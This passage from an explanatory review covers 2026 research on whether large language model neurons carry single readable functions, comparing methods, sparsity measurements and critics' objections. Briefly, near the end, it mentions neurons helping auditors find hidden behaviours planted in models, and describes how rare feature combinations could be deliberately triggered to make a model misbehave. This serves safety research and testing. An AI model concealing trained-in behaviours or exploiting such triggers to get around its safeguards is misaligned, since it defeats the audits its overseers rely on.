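The rest of the gap came from how researchers choose the neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value in one sentence to its value in a matching sentence, and averages the slope of m along the way. Its replacement, RelP, treats each curve in the model as a straight line through the origin that gives the right value for the current sentence. For example, Llama's gated neurons use a curve called SiLU, whose true slope at an input of 1 is 0.93, while RelP's line has a slope of 0.73.

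With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and roughly 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. These circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder latents, and they didn't require a second network, which would add its own errors. In another task, the model had to name the capital of a given city's state. The researchers found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons.

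A small circuit can still consist of neurons that each represent several features. In the toy network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained with a fourth-power loss, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron helped represent 10 to 12 features. Thirty features encoded this way would involve at most about 200 neurons. The agreement task also uses only four sentence templates, so it leaves out most of what a neuron might respond to in other text.

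### What counts as one job

The claim that attracted the most attention came in October 2026, when Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata works at Goodfire and worked on both *Zoom In* and the 2023 attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4.

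A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Qwen3-32B has gated neurons, so each has two poles, and Cammarata counts them separately.

The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. Cammarata counts each as having one main function. Some responses seemed unrelated because the auditing tool looked only at earlier text. In several places where the Titanic neuron seemed to be responding to something else, the next word was "boat".

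The threshold can matter a lot. Suppose a neuron's main feature produces an activation of 1 and ten unrelated features produce 0.2 each. All eleven features are independent, and each is active on 1% of tokens.

| Activations that the researcher reads | Share of all tokens | Share that involve the main feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least half the maximum | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| The strongest 3% | 3% | About 33% |
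| Any activation above zero | 10.5% | About 10% |

Whether a neuron seems monosemantic or thoroughly mixed depends on the rule for which activations count as strong. Cammarata distrusts fixed percentiles and prefers to set the threshold relative to each neuron's own range. That is reasonable for describing a neuron's main role, but it can hide many small ones. In the smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, again judging by strong activations.

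### Neurons that grow by association

Cammarata accepts that neurons respond to different things, but explains this differently from the superposition hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, a model groups features that rarely interfere, whether or not they have anything in common. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training, extends to related patterns, and can then extend from those to others. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

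The finished neuron responds to both the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself", which seem unrelated until one sees the step between them. The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, but Cammarata hadn't yet watched neurons change over training.

The explanation is easy to stretch too far, because a long enough chain of associations could connect almost any two things. To test it, researchers have to follow the neuron through training and check that the links appear in the right order. They could also retrain the model from different starting weights. If relations in the text determine what a neuron groups together, many of the same groupings should recur. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, only 1.3–4.2% of neurons had close counterparts in separately trained copies. That is lower than we might expect if the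 explanation were right, although neurons could start from different patterns by chance and still add new ones only by association.

Recursive generalization also does not easily explain some older examples, such as the Pythia neuron that responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Incidental mixing would explain this neuron even if the two phrases are unrelated.

Even when the account is right, a later layer may have the same problem as it would under superposition. This neuron's activation alone doesn't distinguish "iy" from "do it yourself", so the layer also needs input from other neurons. The grouping still helps the researcher by giving a clue to how the neuron developed.

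### Rereading the first examples

Cammarata also takes back the example that introduced superposition, in which InceptionV1 seemed to store its car feature in dog neurons for a later layer to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

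The example is much less convincing if the model never uses the combination, because packing features together helps only if the model can recover them. A researcher might still recover "car" from the dog neurons with a probe, but this would show only that the neurons contain the information.

Cammarata has also reinterpreted the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. This would make it a detector for a single feature. But the V shape would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs, which *Zoom In* lists among the things that activate it.

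The broader evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the model's size and training data the same. Cammarata now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. In versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broad categories such as cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

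This result bears on the idea that neurons become mixed because there are too few of them. When the toy networks with independent features ran out of neurons, they packed unrelated features together, but these image networks apparently merged related ones. Similarly, when space was short, the linear toy models stored only the sum of features that were always active together. The result therefore fits the mathematics of those models, but it suggests that their usual assumption of independence made mixtures of unrelated features look more likely than they are.

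The argument from coarse neurons has a gap, though. A small network with one neuron for cars may still distinguish kinds of car by combining that neuron with others. Whether those combinations are composition or superposition depends on what the other neurons represent.

Results from other image networks are less encouraging. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components of the activations gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet may have problems that newer architectures avoid, but a network's neurons are not guaranteed to be readable.

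### Following a neuron's connections

Cammarata's essay is informal. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the more technical case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

They first tested how much the weak activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This result partly addresses the worry about hidden mixing at low activations, because a neuron's weak responses can't matter much if the model predicts nearly as well without them.

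However, a small rise in loss can reflect a large change in the model. In the small transformer that Braun and colleagues took apart, a loss 10% above the final value corresponded to less than a tenth of the training. Average loss is also a poor measure of performance on rare tasks that might depend on many weak activations at once.

Tigges and colleagues judged how many functions a neuron has by looking at its connections instead of comparing the texts that activate it. For each important activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had several, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

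This is a better test than reading examples, because two texts that look unrelated may activate the neuron for the same reason. But someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode, and a looser standard gives fewer modes.

The researchers also had AI agents run experiments on the neurons and write descriptions of them. A separate model used each description in three ways:

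- It predicted whether the neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values into the model undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
- It wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

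The 95% figure is the least informative of these, since random text rarely contains examples that almost fit the description. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron for research paper titles did very well on a similar test, even though most of its activations came from section headings. It is much harder to use a wrong description to write text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. But this test only checks whether the description captures what activates the neuron most strongly, so a neuron that also responds weakly to something else could easily pass.

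All three results are strongest for extreme activations. Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They therefore claim that a neuron's important responses have a few describable functions, which is weaker than claiming that every neuron has one meaning.

### One output for unrelated inputs

An MLP neuron can respond to many things, but its output always lies along a single line in the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap therefore judged neurons by what they add to the stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

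The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a tool for reading an output vector. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, each of which measures how much one output changes for a small change in one input. The J-lens averages these matrices over a large number of token positions to produce a single matrix for each layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). We can apply that matrix to a neuron's output vector to estimate which tokens the neuron makes more likely once the later layers have processed its output.

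Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Examining what a neuron adds tests superposition more directly than examining what activates it. In the toy network that computed absolute values, a neuron shared by two features had large outgoing weights to both outputs. If most neurons in Llama served unrelated features that way, their output vectors should contain unrelated concepts, and the lens should often reveal them.

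Reading neurons through the lens could miss some that serve several features. A neuron that serves 11 unrelated features equally, with output directions at right angles, overlaps with each of them by only 0.30, so its list of favored tokens might look like noise instead of two clear concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also report that some token positions contribute very noisy slopes that corrupt the lens's average, and they built an improved version that mostly discards those slopes.

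Neurons such as the one for "John" are a further complication, because the password program and the Gospel author count as two features if features are defined by inputs, but as one if they are defined by outputs. When a model has to produce the same name in both contexts, it makes sense for them to share a neuron. This kind of sharing doesn't hurt the model's predictions, so it isn't evidence that the model ran short of neurons.

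The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons in practical safety work. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and by what they add to the model's computation. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering a model by adding neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models given extra training. Neurons thus carry useful information that can be read without a second network, though their weaker detection compared with trained classifiers suggests that a single neuron often captures only part of a concept.

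### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the result holds more widely, using 17 dense models and six mixtures of experts, all open, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study kept the strongest activations on each token, set the others to zero, and looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within 2.9%.

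The dense models needed a much larger share of their neurons than the 7.8% in the Goodfire experiment. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many on each token.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
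| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number per layer rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The rule is also stricter for larger models because their loss is lower. A rise of 2.9% is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.

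These results are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main function, because a model could need 286,000 perfectly monosemantic neurons to process a token. But nobody can follow that many neurons for every token, so an explanation built from readable neurons may not itself be readable.

They also make it unlikely that each of these neurons supplies a separate feature for later layers to read. The residual stream of the largest Gemma 3 model has 5,376 dimensions. If 4,600 neurons in one layer wrote equally strong, independent features in random directions, the typical false reading would be √(4,600/5,376), or about 0.93 times the size of a real signal. Many of the neurons must be writing related things together or making small adjustments that matter only in total. In either case, it could be hard to tell what a group of neurons does from descriptions of each one.

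The study also corrects the original figure. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting those neurons, inneratom-ai found that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% if all the neurons are selected together under the same limit on loss.

Routing may also account for some of the apparent clarity. An expert's neurons look selective on the tokens they receive, but the router has already sorted those tokens. In two other mixtures of experts, the neurons looked almost as selective when the study sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors. The study hasn't yet repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Cammarata reports that dense models and mixtures of experts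 look roughly similar, so routing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Doubts about the evidence

Many researchers were enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay, but others thought it went too far. In the MIT Technology Review article, as summarized by *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and worried that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the state of interpretability. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

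The article appeared on October 19, before either of the November studies. Potts's description fits the 90% estimate better than it fits the tests in which researchers removed activations, simulated neurons or read their output vectors. Hilton's objection still stands, because it concerns how much of a model people can explain, and labeling each neuron is only a small part of explaining a model. The dispute also has commercial stakes. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

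Another objection is that explanations that work on ordinary text may not be enough. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing with patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behavior, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

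The toy models give a specific reason to try such inputs. Features can share neurons with little harm as long as they are rarely active together, but unusual text may activate them together. Suppose two unrelated features share a neuron and appear together once in ten million tokens. That combination would barely affect the average loss, and a sample of ordinary text would probably miss it, but someone trying to make the model misbehave could produce it on purpose.

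### Large gated models and small ReLU models

The strongest evidence against readable neurons came from the one-layer model that Anthropic (2023) studied, where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The new results don't show that this score was wrong, because the models differ in at least three ways that could matter.

The most obvious difference is size. The one-layer model has 512 neurons in total, while each of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B has 25,600. Having so few neurons puts much more pressure on a model to use each one for several features. Size alone may not be enough, however, since in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, making a dense TinyStories model eight times wider improved its neurons' scores only slightly.

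Depth could help too. A one-layer model has to compute everything in a single step, whereas a deep model can detect simple patterns first and combine them later. A neuron in a late layer can therefore respond to something like the Titanic by combining simpler patterns that earlier layers have detected.

The activation function also affects how sparse the activations are. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers, and the product is large only when both are fairly large. If the inputs to every neuron are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the strongest 7.8% of activations account for about 57% of the total squared activation with ReLU. With gated neurons, they account for about 80% if the gate is treated as a ReLU. So some of the sparsity in modern models could come from the form of the neuron rather than the features it has learned.

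Better tools may also explain part of the difference. The 2023 rater read examples for each neuron, while the 2026 agents could run experiments and follow connections. Applying the newer methods to the old 512-neuron model would show how much of the difference comes from the tools rather than the model. Training ReLU and gated models of the same size on the same text would isolate the effect of the gate.

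### What a layer of readable neurons could still hide

Counting poles separately can miss the simplest kind of superposition. Suppose a gated neuron is strongly positive for French text and strongly negative for cooking. Each pole represents one feature, so both would count towards the 90%. But this is the ±1 code from the toy models, which stores two features in one dimension. If every neuron in a layer of Qwen3-32B worked this way, 25,600 neurons would represent 51,200 features, and every pole would still be readable.

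We don't know how many neurons have two strong poles with unrelated jobs. The neuron for "John" has only negative activations when its gate is open, so in practice it uses a single pole. To measure this kind of packing, researchers would have to report how many neurons use both.

A feature could also be spread across several readable neurons. If an autoencoder latent combines neurons for France, food and restaurants, and it responds to text about French cooking, composition explains it well. If the latent is unrelated to what its neurons mainly respond to, the feature probably depends on their weaker responses, as superposition predicts. Researchers could check which explanation fits for a random sample of latents in a large model. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests composition, because the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, but facts are only one kind of feature.

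None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream, where Linsefors still expects it. Shone and Dunlap give a new reason to think it is there. They moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 112 neurons for each of the 4,096 dimensions they write to. If an output vector means much the same thing in every layer, the model can't avoid overlap simply by giving directions new meanings in each layer. Many neurons could share an output concept, as near duplicates do, but if there are more than about 4,000 distinct concepts, some of them have to overlap.
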